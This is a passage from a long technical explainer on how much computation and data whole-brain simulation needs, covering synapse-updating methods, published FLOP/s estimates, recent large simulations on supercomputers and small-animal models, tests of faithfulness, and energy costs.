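A human brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so the way a program handles synapses can matter more than its neuron model. In the straightforward method, called time-driven simulation, the program updates every synapse at every step. With steps of 0.1 ms, this takes 10^14 × 10^4 = 10^18 updates per second for 10^14 synapses, or 10^19 for the upper estimate of 10^15. Each update takes at least one operation and usually several.

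Updating every synapse at every time step is mostly unnecessary, because most synapses are idle most of the time. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once per second on average, 10^14 synapses receive 10^14 spikes per second, so the program makes 10,000 times fewer updates than one that updates every synapse 10,000 times per second.

A spike's effect lasts for some time, so the program must keep track of it between events. In a simple model, each spike adds a pulse of current that fades exponentially. The program can keep a single running total for all of a neuron's pulses that fade at the same rate. Every 0.1 ms it multiplies each neuron's total by a fixed fraction, and whenever a spike arrives at a synapse it adds that synapse's strength. For 86 billion neurons, this comes to about 9 × 10^14 multiplications and 10^14 additions per second,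 or about 10^15 operations per second in total.

Synapses that weaken with use can't share a total in the same way, because each has its own history, but the program can still skip the time between spikes. Suppose a synapse releases half of its available transmitter at each spike and then recovers exponentially, with a time constant of 800 ms. Just after a first spike, it has 50 per cent left. If a second spike arrives 100 ms later, the program works out in one calculation that the supply has recovered to 1 − 0.5 × e^(−100/800), or 56 per cent. The second spike has 56 per cent of the effect of the first. A time-driven program would need 1,000 steps of 0.1 ms to reach the same answer.

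Event-driven updating only works if a formula gives the state of the synapse after any interval. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the neuron have no such formula, because the gates and the voltage affect each other. A program with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons must therefore update them at every step, even if its synapses are event-driven. The neurons then account for nearly all of the operations, 10^17 per second against roughly 10^15 for the synapses. Some pairs of neurons are also joined by electrical synapses, which need updating at every step too because current flows through them whenever the neurons' voltages differ.

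High firing rates also reduce the saving. Neurons in the human cortex often fire between 0.5 and 4 times per second, but some reach 20 or more during a task. If neurons throughout the brain fired 20 times per second, they would produce 2 × 10^15 events per second. The program also has to order and deliver these events, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this extra work can cancel the benefit in large, densely connected and very active networks. They still expect event-driven synapses to reduce the computation needed to simulate a whole human brain by a few orders of magnitude.

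### The 2008 estimates

Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from the choices described so far. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom covered the widest range of detail in their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They multiplied the number of things a program would have to track by the operations each one needs per step and by the number of steps per second.

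| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections between 10^8 groups | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections between 10^11 neurons | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 |
| Small molecules in the cell's chemistry | 100 amounts in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 1,000 amounts in each compartment | 10^26 |
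| Proteins in different states | ten states for each protein | 10^27 |
| States and locations of proteins | 100 possibilities for each protein | 10^30 |
| Individual molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 |

People usually quote the range as 10^15 to 10^30, leaving out the last row. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the levels requiring 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 were the most plausible.

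The third row is about 20,000 times higher than the figure for five-compartment neurons above. Most of the difference comes from using 10^15 compartments, or about 12,000 per neuron instead of five. The rest appears to come from a mismatch of units. Sandberg and Bostrom list 1,000 operations *per millisecond* for each compartment, which is close to Izhikevich's count, but multiply by 10,000 steps per second instead of 1,000 milliseconds per second. Correcting this gives 10^21. In the second row, the listed factors (10^15 connections, ten operations, 1,000 steps) multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. Neither discrepancy matters much in a range of 15 orders of magnitude, and Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers "quite debatable".

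Even the fastest computers fall far short of what the bottom row requires. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at most, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect these simulations to contribute indirectly, by supplying better numbers for simpler models.

### Carlsmith's four methods

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith instead asked how many operations per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the number.

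The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, adds up the operations needed to model the signals between cells. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published the study, sets out the arithmetic in a summary. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the brain's synapses receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second in total. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, modelling them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to determine when each of 10^11 neurons fires gives the same range. The upper per-neuron figure is roughly enough for a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

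Carlsmith counts spikes, as an event-driven program would, while Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap counts time steps. This difference explains most of the gap between Carlsmith's figures and the roadmap's figure of 10^18 for spiking neurons.

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated that 10^9 calculations per second would do the work of the retina. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10^12 to 10^15. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and movement, and it does considerably more. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14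 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 for the whole brain.

Carlsmith made a similar estimate from programs that recognise objects in photographs. One such program needs about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the human rate of about ten images per second. Carlsmith assumes that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computation, and that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes the assumed percentages and multipliers as "very made-up", so the result's agreement with the mechanistic method is not very reassuring.

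A third method derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and a fourth compares how much information brains and computers move around. Carlsmith discusses the fourth only briefly, but AI Impacts has tried a version of it. It estimated how fast signals pass along the brain's connections, and found that computers with similar communication speeds perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Applying that range to the brain assumes that brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

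Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are personal judgements, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the choice of experts may have favoured lower numbers and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues returned to simulating the brain and calculated the operations needed in two cases. In the simpler one, the neurons are integrate-and-fire models, and each spike produces a current that rises and fades smoothly. In the more complex one, each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and its synapses weaken with use and then recover. They did not intend either case as an upper limit.

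*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain and 5 to 10 × 10^15 for a mouse brain. The report itself gives only about 10^14 for a mouse, based on 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for each of 70 million neurons. The most likely explanation is that the website's figure includes time-driven synapses, which are updated at every time step. A mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres, with 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, has roughly 2 × 10^11 synapses. Updating them all every 0.1 ms takes 2 × 10^15 updates per second, and a few operations per update would give the website's figure for a mouse. The same explanation fits the human figure.

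In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons allows 1 million to 10 million operations per second for an "uncomplicated" neuron with 100 to 10,000 adjustable parameters, or about 10^17 to 10^18 for the whole brain. Per neuron, this is 200 to 2,000 times the 5,000 operations per second that Izhikevich's count implies for an integrate-and-fire neuron. Simple neuron models evidently differ widely in how much computation they need, so estimates can be compared safely only when it is clear what each neuron includes.

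Large computers have already reached these numbers in raw speed. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of a cluster of 100,000 graphics chips belonging to the company xAI at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 10^15 per chip, the speed that Carlsmith considers probably enough. However, the peak figure is for numbers stored in only 16 bits. Near −65 mV, neighbouring values in the standard 16-bit format are about 0.06 mV apart, so if a voltage changed by only 0.02 mV in each step, rounding would erase every change. A program would have to store voltages in some other form or use more bits, which lowers the speed. Moving data can slow the computer down much further.

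### Matching the results or reproducing the steps

The 2025 website's figure of 10^19 is compatible with Carlsmith's 10^15 because it is for a brain emulation, which must follow the brain's own steps, however inefficient they are. Carlsmith's figure is for a computer that may use any method that works.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a bridge. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one existing bridge, made of steel. They could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. That many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, the number of operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms would be enough to match its performance, but may be more than necessary.

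Simulating a device can take far more computation than the device itself performs. A graphics chip with 80 billion transistors might run at 1.5 billion ticks per second and perform 10^15 FLOP/s. A program that simulated the chip using one operation per transistor per tick would need 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so anyone who judged the chip's useful computation by what the simulation requires would overestimate it by a factor of 120,000. A commenter on AI Impacts' page makes a similar point about chemistry. Simulating three large molecules and the few thousand small ones around them takes a powerful computer, but the molecules do less useful computation than a cheap processor from the 1970s.

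The best program that replaces a brain might be simpler than the best program that replaces a single brain cell, even though a brain can't itself be simpler than one of its cells. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this possibility in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* on Overcoming Bias. For it to be true, evolution must have found a very complicated way to produce intelligence, one that depends on details of the cells that no clever model can leave out.

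Hanson doubts it. The cells in most organs do something fairly simple for the body, however complex they are inside. The same seems true of the parts of the brain that researchers have imitated, which handle the first stages of sight and hearing. But a whole brain performs a very wide range of tasks, and Hanson argued that artificial systems had managed only a small range of them.

That last argument is now out of date. Language models write programs, hold conversations and prove theorems, including the 3-SAT result described earlier, while nobody has yet produced a complete working emulation of even a worm's 300 or so neurons. Language models can also run on relatively few operations. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word or part of a word performs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce it, so producing 50 of them per second takes 10^13 FLOP/s. That is one ten-thousandth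 of the rate needed to simulate the brain's neurons with Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

But Hanson's bet was about how complicated the models are, and it is still defensible. The Hodgkin-Huxley model has four equations and a few dozen parameters, and even a very detailed neuron model has far fewer parameters than a large language model. Finding the right parameter values for each cell has been difficult, and so has knowing whether the equations include everything that matters.

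### How much detail is enough

One way to find out how complicated a neuron is is to see how large an artificial network it takes to imitate one. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London did this in 2021 with a large neuron from the cortex. They fed random patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed compartment model of the cell and trained networks to predict its output to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well, whereas an ordinary artificial network represents a whole neuron with a single unit.

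Much of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which passes current only if a transmitter has bound to it and the voltage around it is already raised. Nearby inputs therefore strengthen one another. When the researchers removed these receptors from the compartment model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

If every neuron needed a network like this, Open Philanthropy's summary suggests that the total could reach about 10^21 FLOP/s. With 10^11 neurons, that is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 8,000 times as many as a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model needs. But the result doesn't show that a simulation needs this much. By the counts given earlier, even a neuron with 1,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments needs only about 10^9 FLOP/s, although models with more kinds of ion channel would need more. The size of the imitating network depends partly on how well such networks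 suit the task. The network also imitated a computer model rather than a living cell, and it had to match individual spikes, a precision that a brain that tolerates noisy neurons may not need.

The study is evidence that integrate-and-fire neurons do not faithfully copy real ones. A network of several layers can respond to combinations of inputs that no single threshold on a sum can pick out. It is still unknown whether, or how often, the brain uses this ability for thinking.

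Other omissions might affect a simulation's results more than the number of operations it needs. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, and many of their signals develop over seconds. If each glial cell took as much arithmetic per step as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron but needed a step only every 100 ms, all the glia together would require 10^14 FLOP/s, or 0.1 per cent of what the neurons require. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that spread through the tissue and change how many neurons respond at once, are also slow and imprecise compared with spikes. For these reasons, Carlsmith expects such signals to add little to the total, even if they are essential to what the brain does. A program still has to include the right effects, and researchers have sensors for only a few of the hundreds of modulating signals.

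Leaving out learning is harder to justify. Both of the 2025 scenarios omit long-term changes in synapses, so the simulated brain could not form new memories and would lack part of what thinking means in the functional sense. The number of operations that learning adds depends on the rule for changing synapses. In a common model, a synapse grows stronger if a spike reaches it shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if the order is reversed. An event-driven program can apply this rule by updating a synapse when either neuron fires, which roughly doubles the number of updates, from 10^14 to 2 × 10^14 per second. But simple versions of the rule fail to reproduce the effects of bursts and high firing rates. Some better models track the calcium concentration at each synapse, which depends on the changing voltage nearby. If the program has to update that concentration every 0.1 ms,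 it again needs 10^18 updates per second.

Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, expect that adding learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses. They also point out that learning happens over seconds to months, and that anyone studying it would want simulations that run much faster than the brain. Simulating a month in a day takes 30 times as many operations per second as simulating it in real time, whatever the level of detail.

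Sandberg and Bostrom suggested using experiments to choose the level of detail. Researchers would simulate the same small circuit at several levels, use the most detailed version as the standard, and remove detail until the circuit's behaviour changed. Comparing models only with one another would miss anything that all of them left out, so the standard also has to match recordings from living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can hope to measure the wiring, molecules and activity in the same animal.

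## Brain simulations that have been run, and what limits them

Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. These models use point neurons, and their connections are randomly generated because nobody has mapped the synapses in a human brain. Models with measured wiring exist only for small animals and small pieces of larger brains. Moving data limits the speed of the largest models more than arithmetic does. How closely any model resembles a brain depends mainly on what biologists have measured.

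### The largest runs

A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, joined by a network. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, list earlier brain simulations on such machines. In one of them, 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons, a slow-down factor of about 2,500. Three runs since then stand out for their size or their detail:

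| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Hardware | Slow-down factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point neurons | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments per neuron | 145,728 nodes | at most 32 |
| CerebroSim on LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point neurons | 18,432 nodes | not published |

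*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the Digital Brain, a simulation built at Fudan University in Shanghai from scans of one of the team, Jianfeng Feng. Scanners cannot resolve single neurons, so the team divided the brain into 23,863 cubes, called voxels, each 3 mm wide. They gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They took the probability that any two voxels are connected from a second type of scan, which tracks water moving along nerve fibres. A program then drew the individual connections at random from those probabilities.

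One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times per second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. The time less than doubled even though the firing rate more than quadrupled, so a large part of the computation did not depend on the number of spikes.

The model has far fewer synapses than a brain. Its cortical neurons have 1,000 inputs each, and its cerebellar neurons, which are the majority, have 100. This gives about 24 trillion connections, half the published total of 47.8 trillion, probably because each connection acts through two types of receptor and is counted twice. Wang and Aimone put the total at about a tenth of the brain's synapses.

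Much of the shortfall comes from limited memory. Each graphics chip had 16 gigabytes, for a total of 224 terabytes, or less than five bytes per synapse. Lu and colleagues estimate from their experiments that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times as much hardware, or roughly 126,000 of these chips.

The mouse cortex model has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons but simulates them in much greater detail. A Japanese and American team ran it on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Japan, using biological data from the Allen Institute. Anton Arkhipov, who led the institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that simulating one second took no more than 32 seconds. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, which developed the software, Neulite, lists 15 types of ion channel. Neulite's website calls the neuron model "Perisomatic", meaning "around the cell body". Models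 of this type normally have their active channels there and treat the dendrites as passive cables, so they miss the local spikes that channels on the dendrites can produce.

Published node counts for this run differ because some describe the whole computer. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, the number in the Allen Institute's announcement, but the run used 145,728, according to Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *CerebroSim*. Each node therefore handled about 62 neurons, compared with about six million on each of the Digital Brain's chips.

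Feng and colleagues also give the run's estimated speed as 7.31 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). At that speed, the 32 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity amount to about 26 billion operations per neuron. Simulating a human brain in real time with neurons modeled the same way would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Arkhipov thinks Fugaku has room for a similar model of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons. If the computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, one second of the macaque's brain activity would take about six hours to simulate.

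CerebroSim has the most synapses of the three. Feng and colleagues ran it on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and report that the main stage took about 2,900 seconds of computing time. They don't say how much brain time this covered, so the slow-down factor is unknown.

The number of operations also leaves CerebroSim's speed relative to a brain uncertain. At its sustained speed of 24.44 petaFLOP/s, the computer performed about 7 × 10^19 operations in the run's 48 minutes or so. With steps of 0.1 ms, 86 billion neurons need 8.6 × 10^14 updates per second of brain activity. At 10 operations per update, the run would have covered more than two hours of brain activity, which is faster than a brain. At 1,000 operations per update, it would have covered only 82 seconds, which is about 35 times slower.

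### One per cent of peak speed

Each LineShine node can in theory perform 120.6 trillion operations per second, so 18,432 of them could reach about 2,220 petaFLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 1.1 per cent of that. The mouse simulation did little better, at 7.31 petaFLOP/s on a machine that has reached 442, or 1.7 per cent. Lu and colleagues had also concluded in 2023 that the bottleneck is memory reads and communication, not computation.

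When a spike reaches a synapse, the program has to look up the synapse's target neuron, strength and signal delay, then add the strength to the target neuron's input. If this record takes up ten bytes, reading it from the node's fastest memory, at 8 trillion bytes per second, takes as long as 150 operations, but the program then performs only one or two. A program that only delivered spikes would therefore run at about 1 per cent of the node's peak speed, even with perfectly orderly reading. In practice, the neurons that receive a spike are scattered across memory, which makes reading slower still.

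The network between the nodes has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues divided the brain among 294,912 processes, which are copies of the program running side by side, so each had about 290,000 neurons. If each neuron fires three times per second, the neurons in one process produce about 87 spikes every 0.1 ms, which makes a message of about 350 bytes at four bytes per spike. The measured average was 357 bytes, and each process sent messages to about 19,000 others on average.

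Network links approach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. According to Feng and colleagues, a 357-byte message uses about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity. Adding nodes makes the messages smaller, because each process has fewer neurons. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, efficiency was 93 per cent on 9,216 nodes but fell to 71 per cent on 18,432, because the computer could no longer complete the communication while doing other work.

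### Making better use of the machine

A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, and CerebroSim uses this delay to spread out its messages. On average, a message is ready about 76 time steps before it has to take effect. The program sends urgent messages first and the others when the network has spare capacity. It also bundles messages going the same way and passes them through intermediate processes.

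With the standard method, every process receives all the spikes and throws away those it does not need. Replacing this method improved the performance of the whole simulation by 59 to 262 per cent, depending on the test.

Within each process, several threads of computation deliver spikes, and two of them might change the same neuron's input at once. Programs usually prevent this by making one thread wait. CerebroSim instead assigns each receiving neuron to a single thread, so the conflict never arises. It also keeps the synapses in the fastest memory and starts fetching the next one before finishing with the current one.

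The most drastic remedy is not to store the synapses at all:

1. A neuron fires.
2. The program computes a seed from the neuron's identity and some bookkeeping values.
3. A pseudo-random generator turns the seed into a list of receiving neurons, strengths and delays. The list is the same whenever that neuron fires.
4. The program delivers the spike to the neurons on the list and discards the list.

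Recomputing synapses instead of storing them saves memory, which is scarce, by doing more arithmetic, for which the computer has spare capacity. In a test on 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions, a more compact index of the synapses cut memory use to 65 per cent of the original. Recomputing the synapses as well cut it to 21.8 per cent.

But the method works only for synapses that a random-number generator produced and that never change. It cannot recreate synapses measured under a microscope or altered by learning. Storing 10^14 changeable synapses at ten bytes each would take one petabyte. The nodes have more than 10 petabytes of memory in total, but the synapses would fill about 85 per cent of the fastest memory. A brain that learned would still take longer to simulate, because the program would also have to calculate every change and write it back to memory.

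### Activity without a task

CerebroSim's synapses never change during a run. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought biologists knew too little about it to set its parameters across a whole brain. The model has no task to perform, and its only outside input is random background activity that keeps the neurons firing.

The only brain activity Feng and colleagues show is the spikes of 5,638 neurons from a region that handles touch, simulated under normal conditions and in epilepsy. Firing is more irregular and clustered in the epileptic version. They describe the difference in words and do not compare the spikes with recordings from living neurons. CerebroSim does not think, even in the functional sense, because it has no task and does not learn.

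The Digital Brain came closer to performing a task. Lu and colleagues first adjusted its synapses until its activity matched scans of Feng's brain at rest. They did this on a smaller version with 200 million neurons, then drew the full model's synapses from the same distributions. The functional MRI scans measure changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity. The average correlation between the real and simulated signals was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

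The match is less impressive than it sounds because the adjustments were meant to produce it. Each signal also averages over more than 800,000 neurons in the cortex and comes only once every 0.8 seconds, so a great many patterns of spikes would give the same signal.

Feng then looked at 30 pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each was. Lu and colleagues fed the activity measured in his primary visual cortex into the model and let it spread. The correlation between the simulated activity and the real scans was 0.98 in the region that received this input and 0.53 on average over the whole brain. They also trained a formula on Feng's real brain activity to predict his ratings, then applied it to the simulated activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ratings, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

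So activity spreads through the model somewhat as it does through a brain. But the input came from Feng's brain and the judgement from the formula, so the model neither saw the pictures nor judged them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that matching the scans is a limited test. They also list what the model lacks, including learning, signal delays and the direction of the long-range connections, which their scans cannot show.

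The mouse model has more realistic neurons but does not learn either. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it also leaves out neuromodulators and represents sensory input only roughly. He stressed that a model can run on a supercomputer and still have gaps and errors.

### Small brains with measured wiring

The adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have traced its wiring with electron microscopes. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this wiring into a model of nearly the whole brain. The model is even simpler than CerebroSim in some ways. Every cell is the same integrate-and-fire neuron, and the strength of a connection depends on how many synapses were found in the microscope images. The transmitter that a neuron probably uses determines whether it excites or inhibits others.

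When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that control feeding. They then used light to switch on neurons in living flies and confirmed predictions about which ones trigger feeding movements. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, report that such models also predict the circuits for grooming.

These results show that we can predict a good deal from wiring alone, at least for short paths from the senses to the muscles. The model has no activity until somebody stimulates it, and its synapses do not change, so we can learn little from it about a fly's spontaneous behaviour or memory.

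Connecting a brain model to a simulated body allows more kinds of tests, but makes it harder to tell which part is responsible for the behaviour. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed physical model of a fruit fly that walks and flies realistically. Its movements are controlled by an artificial neural network trained by trial and error, whose connections are not those of a fly's brain. If someone used such a trained controller to connect a model of a measured brain to a body, the simulated fly might walk well even if the brain model were poor. To find out how much the brain model contributed, one would have to replace it with random wiring and see how much of the behaviour disappeared.

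The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. A home computer can run a model of the worm's nervous system, but no model reproduces everything the worm does, which includes finding food, sleeping and learning to avoid harmful smells.

OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, has modelled the worm at every level from ion channels to the moving body. Zanichelli and colleagues write that its neurons send signals to its body but receive none back, and that it can perform only basic crawling. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, also sends signals from the body to the neurons. It has 136 neurons, each with many compartments and 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. It crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical, and removing its synapses impairs its forward movement. Its developers adjusted the synapse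 strengths until the simulated activity resembled that of living worms, but they could check only five types of neuron against electrical recordings.

The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans does not include the strengths of its connections, and it leaves out some signals altogether. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, one type of these chemicals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes them. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections also differ from one worm to the next.

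### How to tell whether a simulation is faithful

One way to test a brain model is to have it predict what the brain will do next. ZAPBench, a benchmark published in 2025, uses a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, made over about two hours while the fish reacted to nine kinds of visual scene. Models receive part of the recording and forecast what follows. The score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity. The benchmark leaves one of the nine kinds of scene out of training to test whether a model can predict activity in an unfamiliar situation.

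So far the models predict the next moment much better than later activity. One of them did not improve when its developers also trained it on recordings from two other fish. The benchmark's recordings capture about one image per second, which is too slow to show the timing of spikes. A model can also score well without containing anything that corresponds to a neuron, so the benchmark is a good test of simulation but not of emulation. The researchers have imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and once they have traced its wiring, they can test how much the wiring improves the predictions.

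Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a behavioural test in 2023, the "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with its surroundings as well as the real animal does. This is harder to pass by imitation than Turing's written conversation, since the animal has to balance, steer and cope with surprises, but it still tests only outputs. For example, simZFish, a simulated young zebrafish that its developers also built as a robot, uses vision alone to hold its position in flowing water, as the living fish does. Each unit of its network stands for a population of neurons, so it behaves correctly without reproducing what any single neuron does.

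Testing for emulation requires interfering with the brain. If neurons A and B always fire together, perhaps A drives B, or perhaps a third neuron drives both. A recording fits either explanation, and a model built on either would match the recording. But if an experimenter silences A, B will stop firing in the first case and keep firing in the second. A faithful model should respond as the animal does to interference with many different neurons, and with combinations that its developers did not use to adjust it. Shiu's fly model has passed some tests of this kind for feeding. Researchers do not yet have standard tests that combine all three approaches, which Zanichelli and colleagues want.

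### Missing data

The Digital Brain shows how few measurements the largest models are based on. It has 49.52 trillion parameters, but the resting scan that Lu and colleagues used to adjust it consists of 400 images of 23,863 voxels, or about 9.5 million numbers. That is more than five million parameters for every measurement, and no amount of computing can determine them all from so little data. Lu and colleagues therefore assumed that the values for neurons of the same type in the same voxel come from a shared distribution, so that they had to estimate only the distributions. As a result, the differences between individual synapses are random in the model, whereas in a real brain they presumably hold much of what a person has learned.

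No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about half of the neurons in the worm and 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish, which are transparent. In mice, researchers can follow about a million of the 70 million neurons. Most of these recordings track calcium, which changes too slowly to reveal every spike. Electrodes can detect individual spikes but reach only hundreds or a few thousand neurons at a time.

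Mapping the wiring is expensive, but it does not have the same physical limits, because a microscope can image preserved tissue over years. However, an electron microscope shows little of the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex mentioned earlier, people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

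Researchers have begun to estimate how much data they would need to predict a worm's neural activity. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict about 20 time steps ahead, or some 15 seconds. They extrapolated from how the errors shrank as they added data, and estimated that predicting 180 steps ahead, about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Such extrapolations can fail, and a model that used the worm's wiring might need less data.

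Since nobody expects to record every neuron in a mammal's brain soon, Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals, such as the worm, fly and zebrafish, to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers could then apply those rules to a larger brain that has been mapped but not recorded. This assumes that the rules carry over from one species to another. Rules learned from the worm may not, since many of its neurons do not fire spikes, so the fly and the zebrafish matter more.

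The case that data is the main limit is strongest for these small animals, because computers are already powerful enough to simulate them and the models are still incomplete. For mammals, computing power is also a limit. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, suggests that emulating a human brain would take something like a whole data centre and is probably a few decades away. Its estimate for the fruit fly and the young zebrafish is three to eight years.

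Some groups plan to model the brain before it has been completely mapped. Stanford University has announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, a model that researchers will train on data they plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the model's usefulness and feasibility are still in question. If the model learns only to predict recordings, it will be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, however accurate its predictions.

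## The energy bill, and chips built to behave like neurons

Moving data takes more time and electricity in large brain simulations than arithmetic does. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate parts of a rodent's brain in detail, used a supercomputer that drew about 400 kilowatts, according to Karbowski (2024) in *Information Thermodynamics*. A whole human brain runs on about 20 watts. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work like networks of spiking neurons, narrow this gap mainly by keeping each synapse's data close to the circuit that uses it.

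### Where the electricity goes

Delivering a spike to a simulated synapse takes little more arithmetic than one addition. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* puts the energy for adding two 32-bit numbers at about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), and the energy for fetching them from memory at about 1.3 million femtojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give a lower estimate for main memory of about 5,000 femtojoules per bit, or 320,000 for the same two numbers.

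Even at the lower figure, reading a ten-byte record for one synapse takes 400,000 femtojoules. Simulating a whole human brain at 10^14 synaptic events per second would take 40 kilowatts to read the records and 2 watts to do the additions.

A brain avoids this energy use because it does not store the strengths of its synapses in a separate memory. The strength of a synapse is a physical property of the junction, so it directly determines how much an arriving spike affects the next neuron.

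Digital precision also takes energy. Each part of a digital circuit is either on or off, so the circuit needs many parts to represent one number. Chirimuuta compares this to signalling with an arm. An arm that can only be up or down conveys one bit, but an arm held at any angle can convey as many messages as an observer can tell apart. A neuron likewise adds its inputs as continuous quantities, by letting their charges combine inside the cell. Ho and colleagues count about 370 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The number grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 5,000. In return, noise affects digital circuits much less.

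Being general-purpose adds further overhead. Ho and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's H100 graphics chip has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock tick, about 30 times as many as the multiplier needs. Some of the extra transistors handle different number formats, and some fetch instructions and direct data around the chip. Software adds to this overhead. A line of code that adds a synapse's strength to a neuron's input becomes a series of instructions, only one of which does the addition. The others work out addresses, load values, store the result and check whether any synapses remain.

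*Is the mind a program?* suggests that neuromorphic computers, which have fewer such layers, can be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than ordinary processors. Measurements on one simulated piece of cortex, described below, show much smaller savings.

### The least energy a bit can take

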